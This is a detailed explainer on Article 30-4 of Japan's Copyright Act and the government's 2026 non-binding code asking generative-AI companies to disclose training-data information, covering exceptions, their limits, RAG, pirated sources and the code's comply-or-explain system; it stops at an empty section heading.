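# Japan's 2026 AI training-data disclosure code and Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act

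## What does Japanese copyright law let AI developers copy without permission?

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets anyone, including a company training a commercial AI system, use other people's works without permission as long as the purpose is not to enjoy what the works express. This exception covers ordinary AI training, though lawyers disagree about some of its limits. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed the current text in 2018, and it took effect on 1 January 2019.

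On 25 August 2026 the Japanese government adopted a code of conduct for companies that develop or provide generative AI. Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, reported that the code is not legally binding and that companies accepting all or part of it will notify the government and publish information about their training data on their websites. The code, available in provisional English translation as the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, has three principles. Under Principle 1, a company publishes an outline of its models, its training data and its measures to protect intellectual property. Under Principle 2, it answers individual inquiries from people in or preparing for legal proceedings about whether a particular web address or similar item was in the data. Under Principle 3,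 it answers the same kind of inquiry from users of the AI system. A company that does not want to carry out a principle may publish its reasons instead.

If a developer may train on an illustrator's drawings without asking her, it is not obvious how she would use a disclosure under the code that they were in the dataset. The information can still be useful to her, partly because the exception in Article 30-4 has limits and partly because the article does not cover what people do with the finished system.

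### Where the copying happens

The code defines generative AI as any AI system built on models that can generate text, images, programs or other content. Such a model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A training program runs through a set of examples, the training dataset, and adjusts the parameters step by step until the model can produce material with similar patterns. Developers of large models take much of this dataset from the web with crawlers, programs that visit page after page and save what they find. A site owner who objects can post a small file called robots.txt that lists the pages that crawlers should not visit, but a crawler can ignore the file and copy those pages anyway.

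Training an AI model involves copying works at two points, according to a teaching text from AXIES, a Japanese association of universities for information technology. The developer copies works when it collects and processes them into a dataset, and again when it feeds the dataset to the training program. Both matter legally because Article 21 of the Copyright Act gives the author the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Tatsuhiro Ueno, a law professor at Waseda University, explains in *‘General Understanding’ on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024) that putting a work into a computer physically replicates it and is therefore a reproduction, even when the copy never leaves the company and the only purpose is machine learning. Without an exception, a developer would need permission from the owner of every protected work in the dataset.

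### What the article says

Article 30-4 permits people to exploit a work "in any way and to the extent considered necessary" if they do not aim to "personally enjoy or cause another person to enjoy" the work's thoughts or sentiments, according to the government's translation (Japanese Law Translation, *Copyright Act*, 1970). The article lists three typical cases, and the permission does not apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

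Whether the exception applies depends mostly on what it means to "enjoy" a work. The official guide to the amendment, the Agency for Cultural Affairs' *デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方* (2019), starts from the dictionary sense of accepting and savouring something of value. From this the agency derives a test of whether the act aims to satisfy somebody's intellectual or emotional needs through viewing, reading or hearing the work. Outward circumstances count as well as the user's stated purpose. The agency gives the example of a company that invites a large public audience to a film and describes the evening as a trial of new imaging technology. The exception would not apply, because the audience would be there to watch a film. It also does not apply when enjoyment is only one of an act's purposes.

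The agency considers it permissible for an engineer to copy paintings to check how faithfully a new printer renders colour, for a researcher to copy texts to trace how the spelling of one word changed, and for an analyst to take a computer program apart to study it. AI training also qualifies because the agency reads "enjoy" as something only human beings do. A machine that processes a novel does not enjoy it, and storing the novel in a training database does not by itself offer it to any reader. The same reasoning covers passing the dataset to another company, as long as the recipient uses it only to develop AI.

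The three typical cases are testing technology for recording or otherwise using works, data analysis, and computer processing in which nobody perceives the work. These are examples, so an act that matches none of them still qualifies if it passes the general test. Training normally falls under data analysis, which item (ii) defines as extracting elements such as words, sounds or images from a large body of works or other data, and comparing, classifying or otherwise analysing them. The agency does not think a large body of data has to come from many works, since the many sounds in a single song can be enough.

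The English text still describes the analysis as "statistical", which can mislead readers who don't have the Japanese. The predecessor of item (ii) included that word, but the Diet deleted it in 2018 to allow other kinds of analysis. The agency's example is deep learning, the method behind current generative models. A table comparing the old and new provisions on the site of SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center, lists the "algebraic" and "geometric" analysis in deep learning as an example of what the change added. Under the Japanese text, neural-network training therefore doesn't fall outside item (ii) merely because it may not be statistics.

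The second apparent restraint, the phrase "to the extent considered necessary", seems to have little force for training. The agency repeats that any use must stay within the necessary extent but names no quantity, so a developer whose model improves with more data can argue that it needs nearly all of it. The agency's one concrete warning is that if someone testing paper or printers copies artworks well beyond what the test requires, this may suggest that the aim was enjoyment all along.

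The proviso withdraws the exception where the use would "unreasonably prejudice the interests of the copyright owner", given the kind of work, its purpose and how it is used. The agency considers whether the use conflicts with the market for the owner's work or obstructs a market that might develop later. Its standard example is copying a database that somebody already sells for data analysis. What else the proviso covers is partly unsettled, according to the Japanese law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). The firm expects some clarity from two pending suits against the AI search company Perplexity, one by the Yomiuri Shimbun newspaper group and one by the Asahi Shimbun and the Nikkei jointly.

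### How Japan arrived at it

The Diet added the first version, Article 47-7, to the Act in 2009. It allowed people to record works on a storage medium, or adapt them, for computerised data analysis. The only works it excluded were databases made for data analysts. Ueno calls it the world's first exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of material. Britain followed in 2014, Germany in 2017, France in 2018 and the European Union, by directive, in 2019.

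Under the 2009 rule a company could already copy works, train a model on them and keep everything in-house. What it could not do was let the data travel. In Storia Law's *Evolving Paradise for Machine Learning*, the attorney Taichi Kakinuma lists three practices that remained infringements:

- preparing a training dataset so that others could build models from it, and selling it or posting it online;
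- selling or giving away a dataset after training one's own model on it;
- sharing a dataset among the members of a consortium.

The 2018 amendment made all three lawful.

Industry had pressed for a broader, open-ended clause like American fair use, under which a court weighs several factors to decide whether an unlicensed use was fair. The government's copyright advisers considered this, surveyed about 3,700 Japanese companies, and advised against it in 2017. The agency's guide gives their reasons. Most Japanese companies prefer clear rules and dislike litigation, so a vague permission would not encourage them much. The public understood copyright poorly, so a vague permission might encourage infringement instead. Japan also has no statutory damages, fixed sums a court can award without proof of loss, so owners who sue often spend more than they recover.

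That last reason also matters for creators' claims, because the people who designed the exception assumed that copyright litigation in Japan is often not financially worthwhile. Better information about training data might make a case cheaper to prove, but it would not increase the award.

The advisers sorted unlicensed uses into three groups instead of recommending fair use: uses that normally cause owners no harm, uses that cause slight harm, and uses that serve a public policy. They wanted the most flexible wording for the first group, which includes Article 30-4.

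### Why the drafters thought training harmless

The agency argues that copyright protects the money a work earns when people pay to read, watch or listen to it. The law secures that payment by giving the owner control over copying and transmission, which happen earlier. If nobody is going to read, watch or listen to a copy, the owner loses no paying audience. On this view, the copying infringes in form but does not harm the interest copyright exists to protect, so the law can permit it.

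In an earlier article, *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes* (2021), Ueno puts the theory more strongly, arguing that use without an enjoyment purpose lies outside the inherent scope of copyright. On that view, Article 30-4 is more a statement of where owners' rights stop than a concession by owners. Ueno concedes that this may sound unusual but points to similar theories in Europe. Some of these would leave data mining largely outside copyright because the miner does not use the work "as a work".

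The theory's weak point is that it settles by definition whether such copying harms copyright owners, which one might have expected the drafters to investigate. Kakinuma, who accepts the theory, acknowledges that works have economic value beyond the satisfaction of an audience, including what people would pay to use them for data analysis or AI development. The Copyright Act does not protect that part of their value. So an owner who could have sold a training licence does lose something, but the Act does not protect against that loss unless the proviso applies.

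The drafters also had technologies other than generative AI in mind. The agency's examples from 2019 are mostly search, software analysis, product testing and AI development in general. The one closest to generative AI is a computer-generated 3D film of a real place, built from photographs of it. The agency would allow the photographs to be copied for that purpose, but not if viewers could recognise their essential expressive features in the finished film. Much of the later dispute is over the same issue, but the caveat does not cover a model whose output resembles no particular photograph and still competes with photographers for work.

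The spread of generative AI in 2023 reopened the argument. A subcommittee under the Agency for Cultural Affairs spent seven meetings on how to read the existing law. Its draft, released for comment in early 2024, received 24,938 responses, 73 of them from organisations. The Cultural Council's final document, *AI と著作権に関する考え方について* (2024), known in English as the General Understanding, did not change the statute. Its opening page states that it has no binding legal force and may need revision as case law and technology develop. The agency's 2019 guide carries a similar warning. Both are good evidence of how officials read Article 30-4, but a court could read it differently.

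### How wide the permission is

Ueno, who sat on that subcommittee, has long called Japan a "paradise for machine learning" and considers its exception more robust than those of other countries for four reasons. Anyone may rely on it for any analytical purpose, so it applies equally to universities and to companies building commercial products. Copyright owners cannot opt out. The exception also permits acts other than copying. Finally, the developer needs neither lawful access to the work nor a lawful copy of it.

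The legal position had not changed by September 2026, when Abe, Ikubo & Katayama described it in much the same terms in a chapter for Chambers. The firm adds that "in any way" covers annotating works and supplying them to third parties. It also notes that Japanese law gives copyright owners no opt-out, whereas EU law lets them reserve their rights against commercial data mining. The same rules apply to Japanese and foreign owners and developers.

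Article 30-4 also covers unpublished works. The agency reasons that a developer who gathers material from the internet in bulk cannot realistically check whether each item was posted with the owner's authority. It adds that, since nobody will be enjoying the copies, the lack of authority does not by itself make the harm unreasonable.

Article 30-4 has no opt-out, so a photographer who uses robots.txt to refuse AI training is only making a request. A developer whose crawler ignores the file does not lose the exception for that reason alone, though a technical block can count as evidence in some arguments about the proviso. Robots.txt does have legal force under a separate provision, Article 47-5. According to the SOFTIC table, internet search services that display snippets of works under that provision must not use material that a site owner has closed to collection through robots.txt or a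 password.

This leaves copyright owners with little to sell to AI developers. Chambers reports few public examples of licences for AI training content in Japan and no established market practice. It does not attribute this to Article 30-4, but developers have an obvious reason not to pay for content they may copy for free.

### Training and output

Article 30-4 covers the copying a developer does to build a model, but it does not excuse infringing pictures, songs or text that the model later generates. Ueno qualifies the "paradise" label with the same distinction.

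AXIES treats the use of a trained system as a separate, later stage. A user types or uploads a prompt, which may itself contain a protected work, and the system generates material that the user may then publish or sell. Generating the material and publishing it can each infringe copyright, under the same two conditions that apply to a human artist. The material must be similar to an existing work, and it must depend on that work, meaning that it was based on the work and not created independently. Similarity requires shared original expression. A picture in an illustrator's general style shares only an idea with the illustrator's work, and Japanese copyright does not protect ideas. But a picture in which people can directly recognise the distinctive expression of one of the illustrator's drawings meets the similarity condition, and it can infringe even if the training was lawful.

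A creator's complaint about the copying done for training therefore succeeds only if the developer falls outside Article 30-4, but the exception is no defence to a complaint about a particular output. The training data can matter to both complaints, because whether a work was in the dataset bears on dependence.

Article 30-4 has no lawful-access requirement, so a developer may be able to train on copies from pirate sites without the training itself infringing copyright. But Chambers warns that if the developer knew the copies were pirated when it collected them, and users of the resulting system later generate infringing material, that knowledge raises the risk that a court will treat the developer as an infringer along with the user.

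## When does Article 30-4 not cover AI training?

AI training falls outside Article 30-4 mainly when the developer has an enjoyment purpose alongside the purpose of analysing data, or when the copying harms the copyright owner enough to trigger the proviso. The condition that copying must not exceed the necessary extent adds little further restriction, because the Cultural Council's subcommittee accepts that deep learning needs a very large number of works.

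Nearly all the detail on these limits comes from the General Understanding of March 2024, which is not binding. The subcommittee explained that copyright law governs relations between private parties, so courts decide each case on its facts and no ministry sets the standards. It wrote guidance because there were hardly any judgments on generative AI. The Japan Copyright Office, in *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan*, describes the aim as addressing public concerns "without waiting for court precedents to accumulate". The thirteen members were eight academics, four practising lawyers and a serving judge from the intellectual property division of the Tokyo District Court, so a court would probably take their shared views seriously. Where they disagreed, the document usually records an "opinion" in a footnote, which carries much less authority.

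Courts had barely tested these readings, if at all, by early September 2026. Abe, Ikubo & Katayama, in the Chambers chapter on Japan, knew of few if any Japanese decisions that directly address copying by AI models, and the newspapers' suits against Perplexity were still pending. The subcommittee planned to revise its text as necessary, but there is no sign that it has. The Cabinet Office's April progress report, *「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況* (2026), lists only the original text and a July 2024 checklist that the Agency for Cultural Affairs based on it. In August 2026 the Cabinet Office still listed the handling of training data among the new problems that AI was creating for intellectual property law. The Diet amended the Copyright Act on 17 June 2026, but the newspaper Shimbun Akahata describes the change as giving performers and record producers a right to payment when shops and similar premises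 play background music.

The limits of Article 30-4 matter only where Japanese law governs the copying. The subcommittee considers Japanese law more likely to apply when the program that collects the training data runs on a server in Japan. A developer that collects its data and trains its model entirely abroad may have to justify the copying under foreign law.

### Training a model to reproduce its sources

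Article 30-4 does not cover a use if any of its purposes is enjoyment of the work. This rule can exclude AI training even if a machine cannot enjoy a novel, because it also applies when the aim is to let another person enjoy the work. A developer can have that aim if it wants the finished model to show people what the training works express.

The problem arises mostly in further training, or fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model with a smaller set of examples. Copying works for further training needs permission if the developer intends the model to output all or part of the works' creative expression. The Cultural Council's clearest example is deliberate overfitting, where the developer trains the model so closely on certain works that it reproduces them. Chambers' *Some Legal Issues Concerning the Use of Copyrighted Works* gives the example of a developer who collects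 many Mickey Mouse pictures to build an image generator that produces only similar characters. The developer is analysing the pictures, but also wants the essential features of Mickey Mouse to reappear.

The enjoyment must concern the works that the developer copied, as when a company wants its image generator's output to contain the expression of particular training works. The subcommittee notes that merely hoping people will enjoy the generated images does not count.

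A harder case is a developer who uses a small dataset to influence the model's output strongly, for example with the common technique LoRA (low-rank adaptation), but doesn't intend to reproduce anything in the dataset. The subcommittee would ask whether the developer aimed to generate material in which people can directly perceive the creative expression of the training works. That aim is an enjoyment purpose, and without it Article 30-4 still applies. The answer may be less favourable to the developer when all the examples come from one artist. The works may share only a style, which copyright does not protect, but they may also share protected expression, such as a character who appears in every drawing.

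Whether Article 30-4 applies depends on the developer's purpose at the time of copying, and outsiders rarely have direct evidence of that purpose. They can see the model's later outputs, but the subcommittee gives those limited weight. An output that overlaps with a training work does not ordinarily prove an enjoyment purpose, but if such outputs occur remarkably often, a court may treat that as one factor in inferring one.

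Ueno recounts that the December 2023 draft referred only to frequent overlap, and that he objected in January 2024. He worried that businesses would feel obliged to prevent frequent overlap to keep the exception. The subcommittee then added the word "remarkably" but did not specify how frequent the overlap must be.

The frequency of overlap between a model's outputs and its training data should be only one factor in judging the developer's purpose. A model can memorise a picture without the developer intending it, for instance because the dataset contained many copies. Users can also cause overlap by repeatedly asking for copies of a famous character, and the Cultural Council would not count those results as evidence of the developer's purpose. Some members thought that effective technical measures against infringing outputs could support a developer's claim that it had no enjoyment purpose.

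Besides learning that her work was in the dataset, a creator would need to know what the developer was trying to achieve with it. Internal instructions for the fine-tuning would be the best evidence. The composition of the fine-tuning dataset could also help, since a developer would find it harder to give an innocent reason for using a set made up of one illustrator's drawings than for including the same drawings among billions of other images.

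Ueno reports that some lawyers, including Yasuyuki Echi and Makiko Takabe, reject this route. They argue that data analysis can never have an enjoyment purpose in the relevant sense, because item (ii) of Article 30-4 lists it as an example of non-enjoyment use. The wording gives this argument some support. Ueno responds by pointing to Article 47-5, which also covers data analysis and permits a limited amount of the analysed work to appear in the results. He finds it understandable that the subcommittee would apply only Article 47-5 when a developer contemplates outputting the training works, and reserve Article 30-4 for analysis without such output.

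The disagreement may change few outcomes. According to the Chambers article that gives the Mickey Mouse example, lawyers who take the dissenting view would still find infringement there, but under the proviso. The disagreement could still change what a creator has to show, because the developer's purpose is decisive under the subcommittee's reading, while a court applying the proviso would have to consider harm to the owner's interests.

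When Article 30-4 does not apply, another exception may. The Cultural Council notes that Article 30(1) allows people to copy works for private use at home or within a similarly small circle. A hobbyist could therefore collect an illustrator's drawings to fine-tune a model for personal use but, unlike a developer relying on Article 30-4, could not pass the dataset on to others. Article 35, which covers copying in schools, may also permit some training.

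### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches a database or the web for material relevant to the user's question, adds what it finds to the prompt, and generates an answer. The underlying model may never have trained on those documents. RAG still involves copying at the development stage, because operators often convert the documents into vectors (lists of numbers that make it easy to search by meaning) and store these in a database.

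The Cultural Council applies the same test to copying works into a database that an AI system uses to produce answers as it does to fine-tuning. Article 30-4 can cover the database if the operator does not intend the answers to contain the works' creative expression. A system that reads news articles and returns only the facts could qualify, since copyright does not protect facts. But Article 30-4 does not apply if the operator builds the database so that answers will reproduce all or part of the articles' creative expression. This purpose should usually be easier to establish than the purpose of fine-tuning, because the service's design shows what it is meant to display.

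An operator whose use falls outside Article 30-4 may still be able to rely on Article 47-5. That article lets providers of computerised search or data analysis results make minor and incidental use of works already transmitted to the public. Whether a use is minor depends on factors such as the proportion and amount of the work used and how precisely the service displays it, but the article sets no percentage. A use is incidental if it accompanies the search result or analysis and is not the main service.

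Ueno gives two examples from earlier guidance. A plagiarism checker may show the passages that match a suspect article, and a service that recommends medical treatment may show extracts from the case reports behind the recommendation. In both cases the user wants the analysis, and the extracts let the user check it. The Cultural Council contrasts this with a system that generates a new picture containing the creative expression of an existing one. The existing picture is then part of the result, so its use is not incidental and the operator needs permission.

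Article 47-5(2) also permits copying in preparation for a minor use, which can include building the vector database. The operator may therefore store whole articles even though it may show only small parts of them. If it shows more, it generally needs a licence. A retrieval service that counts as an internet search service would presumably also have to respect robots.txt.

These distinctions matter to news publishers. An answer that links to an article and quotes one sentence could reasonably be considered minor, but one that reproduces most of the article's wording could not. Many answers paraphrase at length, and a court would first have to decide whether the paraphrase contains any protected expression.

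### Databases sold for analysis

The proviso matters only when a use has no enjoyment purpose. Its only undisputed application is to copying a database that is sold for data analysis, since the developer is then taking for free what the owner sells to developers.

According to the Cultural Council, this also applies to databases sold online as downloads or through an API, a channel through which one computer program requests data from another. The subcommittee's example is a website that lets people read its articles and separately charges for an API that supplies data arranged for analysis. A developer that collects the articles from the public pages without paying for the API may in effect be copying the database. This can be true even if the developer takes only part of the database, as long as that part reflects the creativity of the whole.

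Ueno stresses how much a publisher would have to establish:

- The collection must be a "database work", which means that somebody chose or systematically arranged its contents in a creative way. In a newspaper archive, he locates that creativity in the choice of which events to cover.
- The publisher must have organised the database for easy analysis. Ueno does not think that licensing an ordinary article archive for data mining is enough, and the subcommittee noted a similar opinion.
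- What the developer collected must be similar to the database, so it has to reproduce enough of that creative selection. A few hundred scattered articles might not.

Even then, only the owner of the copyright in the database would have a claim. After repeated comments from Ueno, the subcommittee added the words "in relation to" the database work at the last stage to make clear that the proviso would not apply to the individual articles. A freelance journalist whose articles are in the archive would gain nothing from the newspaper's claim, even if it succeeded.

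Official advice on this point has not always been clear. The Agency for Cultural Affairs' *Checklist & Guidance on AI and Copyright* (July 2024) was meant partly to help creators protect and exercise their rights. Ueno quotes it as advising that they can legally prevent unauthorised training by having a collection that includes their work sold as a dataset for AI training. He warns that this could mislead creators, because under the General Understanding they still could not object on the basis of copyright in their own works.

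Lawyers also disagree about whether the proviso covers anything besides such databases. Ueno thinks it essentially does not for uses that were already lawful under the 2009 rule. The 2018 amendment was supposed to widen the permission, and a Diet committee resolved that acts covered by the old exceptions should remain covered. Echi disagrees, and the text of the proviso gives him some support because it refers to unreasonable prejudice in general and does not mention databases. The Cultural Council took no side, and stated in a footnote that its examples do not necessarily exclude others. The Chambers article on generative AI suggests that Japanese courts could borrow the factors of American fair use, including the effect on the market for the work. That would give creators more arguments, but no Japanese authority requires it.

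### Access blocks and terms of use

Because Article 30-4 has no opt-out, copyright owners have looked for other ways to refuse AI training. In December 2023 the Agency for Cultural Affairs listed as an open question whether the proviso applies when a developer bypasses a technical measure that blocks copying for training. The subcommittee eventually concluded that it can, but only as part of the argument about databases.

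According to the Cultural Council, an owner's objection does not by itself take AI training outside Article 30-4. Copyright exceptions exist so that people can use works without consent, and they would have little effect if any objection could remove them. But a block can be evidence that the owner plans to sell the material. If a publisher blocks AI crawlers through robots.txt or a password, and has previously sold or licensed databases for analysis, a court could infer that it intends to sell a database containing the material on the site. A developer that then circumvents the block and collects a large part of the site may be obstructing the future market for that database, and the proviso can apply.

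The subcommittee had in mind publishers like the New York Times, the Financial Times, the Guardian and Germany's Axel Springer. The first three block crawlers that collect AI training data and offer separate licences and APIs for data mining. Axel Springer blocks these crawlers on its news sites and licenses articles to OpenAI. At the time, robots.txt offered no way to exclude all AI crawlers without also excluding others, so the subcommittee considered that blocking several of the main AI crawlers could support the inference. If a site blocks none of them, its owner seems less likely to be selling data, though some members thought this should matter only in deciding whether the developer had been negligent.

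Some members disagreed, arguing that evading a block would not necessarily obstruct a future sale, or that the proviso should not apply even if it did. The argument again protects only the database, so an illustrator who blocks crawlers from her portfolio but has never sold or planned to sell a dataset has no evident way to use it.

A website's terms of use may give its owner a separate claim. Abe, Ikubo & Katayama note in the Chambers chapter that a developer who agrees to terms that forbid scraping may be liable for breach of contract. The breach would not make the copying a copyright infringement, and Chambers' article on these issues gives several reasons why the terms may be unenforceable. The user must have had notice of them before the transaction, so putting them on a page that visitors need never open may not be enough. The Civil Code also excludes standard terms that unfairly restrict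 the other party's rights, and users may not expect a clause that forbids something copyright law allows. A court could also hold the clause void as contrary to public policy. A study group on intellectual property saw a significant possibility of this because such clauses could defeat the purpose of Article 30-4, though it thought the result would depend on the circumstances.

### Training aimed at one creator's style

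Of the subcommittee's disagreements that concern individual artists, the most heated was over style. Suppose a company trains a model intensively on one manga artist's works. The model then produces thousands of pictures in the artist's style, none of which shares the protected expression of any particular drawing, and publishers start using them instead of commissioning the artist. The dispute is about whether the artist's loss can make the earlier copying for training unlawful. Nobody disputes that the pictures themselves do not infringe, since they share only a style.

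The Cultural Council's main view is that an artist's loss of business to AI outputs does not take training outside Article 30-4 if the outputs contain none of the expression in the works that the developer copied. The article's proviso protects "the interests of the copyright owner" in those works, and copyright allows competition from outputs that contain none of their expression.

Several members disagreed, arguing that the interests mentioned in the proviso are not necessarily the same as the damage an infringement causes, and that a court can consider them separately. On that reading, the proviso could apply when AI outputs displace demand for a particular creator or work. According to Ueno, this is the only minority opinion the subcommittee put in the main text instead of a footnote. The subcommittee attributed it to "a certain number" of members. In related published arguments, Echi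 and another scholar, Toshiya Kaneko, point out that training a model specifically on one creator could damage the future market for that creator's works.

Ueno finds the minority view doubtful for three reasons. First, the loss does not come from harm to anything copyright protects, so he does not see how it would "unreasonably" prejudice the owner's interests. Second, he compares AI training with reverse engineering, in which a programmer takes a competitor's program apart to study it. Article 30-4 clearly permits this, and nobody suggests it becomes unlawful if the programmer then writes a rival product using the same unprotected ideas. Third, he worries that the minority's interpretation could discourage the development of specialised models.

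The minority can reply that the proviso already protects something other than an audience's enjoyment. When a developer copies a database sold for analysis, nobody reads the copy for pleasure, yet everyone agrees that the owner suffers a relevant loss. But that developer takes the product itself without paying for it, whereas a style model competes with the artist without delivering her drawings to anyone. If competition alone triggered the proviso, it would be hard to confine the rule to models that imitate one artist, since general image generators also take work from illustrators. A court therefore seems more likely to follow the majority, although the wording of the proviso also permits the minority's reading.

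An artist in this position may have better arguments. Works by one person sometimes share protected expression as well as a style, and a developer who wants the model to reproduce that expression has an enjoyment purpose. The Cultural Council also left open an ordinary tort claim, which would not depend on Article 30-4, if the person generating the pictures intentionally or negligently harms the artist's business or personal interests.

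### Pirated sources

Before the General Understanding, an official statement had suggested that the source of the training data did not matter. *Japan's New Draft Guidelines on AI and Copyright* (National Law Review, 2024) cites reports that Keiko Nagaoka, then the minister responsible for culture, told a committee that companies could use works for training regardless of "whether it is content obtained from illegal sites or otherwise".

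The subcommittee was more critical of the practice but did not declare it unlawful. Like the agency in 2019, it accepted that developers often cannot tell whether a copy is authorised. Infringing copies online range from entire manga series on pirate sites to social media posts that quote slightly more than the law allows, and a developer that crawls the web will almost inevitably collect some.

The Cultural Council wrote that developers should strictly refrain from collecting training data from sites they know host pirated works. It was concerned that crawlers could make these sites easier to reach or bring the sites' operators advertising revenue. It therefore suggested that copyright owners give developers lists of known pirate sites to exclude. The National Law Review reports that the subcommittee added this suggestion after the public consultation.

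The main consequence the General Understanding describes for a developer who ignores this advice is the increased risk, mentioned earlier, of sharing responsibility for infringing outputs. It does not say that the developer loses the protection of Article 30-4. Some members thought the same risk would also increase if an owner notified the developer that a particular copy was pirated and the developer did nothing to keep the work's expression out of the model's outputs.

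Piracy does not by itself end the exception, because Article 30-4 has no condition about where the copy came from and a developer who analyses a pirated novel adds no readers. One could object that a developer who takes ten thousand novels from a pirate site also avoids buying them, which looks like a loss in the ordinary market for books. Some members of the subcommittee were open to this kind of argument, and wrote in a footnote that the proviso is more likely to apply if the developer knew, or ordinarily should have known, that it was training on pirated copies. Although it is only an opinion, this footnote is the best support in the General Understanding for a creator who wants to challenge the training itself.

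Article 30-4 does not cover copying one artist's work to fine-tune a model that will reproduce its expression, wherever the work came from, because the copying has an enjoyment purpose. If the developer knowingly took the work from a pirate site, it may also be harder for them to avoid responsibility for the model's outputs.

The table sets out the fact about training that each route needs, and how firmly the General Understanding supports the route.

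| Route | Training fact needed | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment purpose in further training | The developer copied the works to make the model output their creative expression | Main view; some lawyers say data analysis can never have this purpose |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The operator stored the work so that answers would contain its expression, and the use is more than minor or not incidental | Main view; Article 47-5 may still permit minor, incidental use |
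| Database sold for analysis | The developer copied a creative part of the database, directly or by collecting its contents elsewhere | Undisputed in principle; protects only the database |
| Access block | The crawler evaded a block and collected much of a site whose owner appears to be planning to sell a database for analysis | Main view, with dissent; protects only the database |
| One creator's style | The developer aimed the training at one creator, and the outputs displace demand for that creator's work | Minority view |
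| Pirated source | The developer knew, or should have known, that it was copying pirated works | Not enough under the main view; some members would count it towards the proviso |

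## What does the code ask companies to publish?

The code asks companies for a general description of their AI systems and training data, not a list of the works they copied, and no official checks what they write. Such a description would give a creator at most a starting point for showing that a developer trained on her drawings in order to reproduce them, or knowingly collected pirated copies.

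### Which companies the code covers

The code applies to developers and providers of generative AI. A developer builds a generative AI system and in substance makes it available to the public. A provider builds such a system into an application, product or business process and offers the resulting service to the public. In the Japanese text of the final draft, which is clearer on this point than the provisional English translation, "the public" means either people in general or a large number of specified people, so a service with ten thousand registered subscribers would qualify.

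Individuals can be developers under the code's wording, as companies can, whatever their purpose. A hobbyist who fine-tunes an image generator on one artist's drawings and posts it online for anyone to use could therefore be covered, although few hobbyists would probably send a notice to the Cabinet Office.

The code covers a foreign company that offers its system or service to Japan, wherever training took place. A system or service counts as offered to Japan if Japanese people can use it. The code therefore reaches further than Japanese copyright law, which may not apply to copying that a developer does entirely abroad. In the seminar slides *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード*, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026) gives Google and OpenAI as examples of the kind of company this rule is meant to cover. He adds that Japan cannot make a foreign company accept the code.

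The code does not cover people who only do research and development and offer nothing to the public. In principle, it also excludes contractors who handle one part of the work for a developer or provider, such as collecting data, training the model or connecting it to other software. A firm that crawls the web for a developer therefore has nothing to publish, although the developer should mention data from third parties in its own disclosure.

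The third group is companies whose systems use one organisation's own data and serve only that organisation or a limited set of users it chooses. In the Cabinet Office's example, Company A offers a general-purpose AI system to the public. Company B licenses it, adapts it to Company C's internal work using C's data, and supplies the result to C. The code does not cover B as long as the system generates content based only on C's data. It does not cover C either, even if C offers the system to its own customers as a chatbot.

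The proviso in that example may be hard to meet. Watanabe warns companies to be careful about relying on this exclusion, because a general-purpose model usually contributes something of its own to an answer, even when it retrieves C's documents first. One member of the expert panel, the Cabinet Office study group that discussed the drafts, could not tell why C's customers would still be a "limited" circle if C had a great many of them. The exchange appears in the minutes of the panel's 18 August meeting, the Cabinet Office's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）* (2026).

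The fourth exclusion covers systems specialised for one industry that are very unlikely to generate infringing material. Examples are systems that almost always output statistics or predictions to support decisions, or material in which nobody can directly perceive the creative expression of an existing work. Ueno, who also sits on the panel, asked why a general-purpose service that reliably prevents infringing output shouldn't be excluded too. Another member, Tamura, made a similar point about AI for robots and other machines. Officials kept the restriction to specialised systems because they feared companies would otherwise use the exclusion as a loophole.

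This last exclusion depends on a system's outputs, not its training data. That fits the enjoyment-purpose test reasonably well, since the developer of a demand-forecasting tool is unlikely to want it to reproduce a novel. It fits the proviso less well, because a developer could copy a news database that its owner sells for analysis, use it to train a forecasting tool for one industry, and have nothing to disclose under the code.

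Other industry-specific systems fall under the code, but a company that builds one on someone else's general-purpose model is responsible only for what it added. The code assumes the supplier of the general-purpose model will make its own disclosure. If the supplier has not accepted the code, readers may learn about a small set of specialist documents but nothing about the much larger body of data used to train the general-purpose model.

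### How comply or explain works

The option of giving reasons instead of carrying out a principle makes this a "comply or explain" code. A company that accepts it goes through these steps:

1. It states on its website that it accepts the principles.
2. It publishes there what it does under each principle, and its reasons for any principle it does not carry out.
3. It sends a notice to the Cabinet Office's Intellectual Property Strategy Promotion Office, the secretariat for the code.
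4. The secretariat adds the company to a public list with a link to the company's page.
5. The company reviews each item every year "as a general rule" and announces any update.

On the Cabinet Office's notification form, a company gives its name, its representative, a contact person and the address of the web page, but no information about training data. Before listing a company, the secretariat confirms that the business operates and that the page exists. It does not check whether the page is accurate or consistent with the code, and it does not answer questions from third parties about it. It began accepting notices on 26 October 2026, as Kanehiro Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*.

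Companies face no penalty for not accepting the code, or for accepting it and then publishing very little. The government took the method from corporate governance, specifically the stewardship code, which asks institutional investors to follow certain principles or explain why they don't. Watanabe also compares it with Japan's Corporate Governance Code, but the Tokyo Stock Exchange's listing rules back that code, whereas an AI company can ignore the new one. The government expects explanations only from companies that have accepted the code, so if a company hasn't, a creator can only see that its name is missing from the list.

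A company that accepts the code may claim to carry out a principle while its terms of service restrict disclosure so far that in substance it does not. It then has to explain separately why it adopted the restrictive clause, and pointing to the clause is not enough. The secretariat will not hold companies to this, so that is left to creators, users, journalists and business customers.

The code weakens that public pressure. Under the detailed provisions of Principle 1, everyone should refrain from immediately criticising a company merely because it has not disclosed part of the outline. This may encourage nervous companies to take part, but the code has no sanction other than public opinion.

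Business customers could matter more. Watanabe expects large Japanese companies to ask AI suppliers whether they have accepted the code and how fully they have explained themselves, and he advises adding this to procurement checks. One panel member, speaking for AI companies, evidently thought the code could become less voluntary in practice. He asked the government to ensure that it does not become an excessive obstacle in public tenders or stock exchange listing reviews.

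### Models and training data

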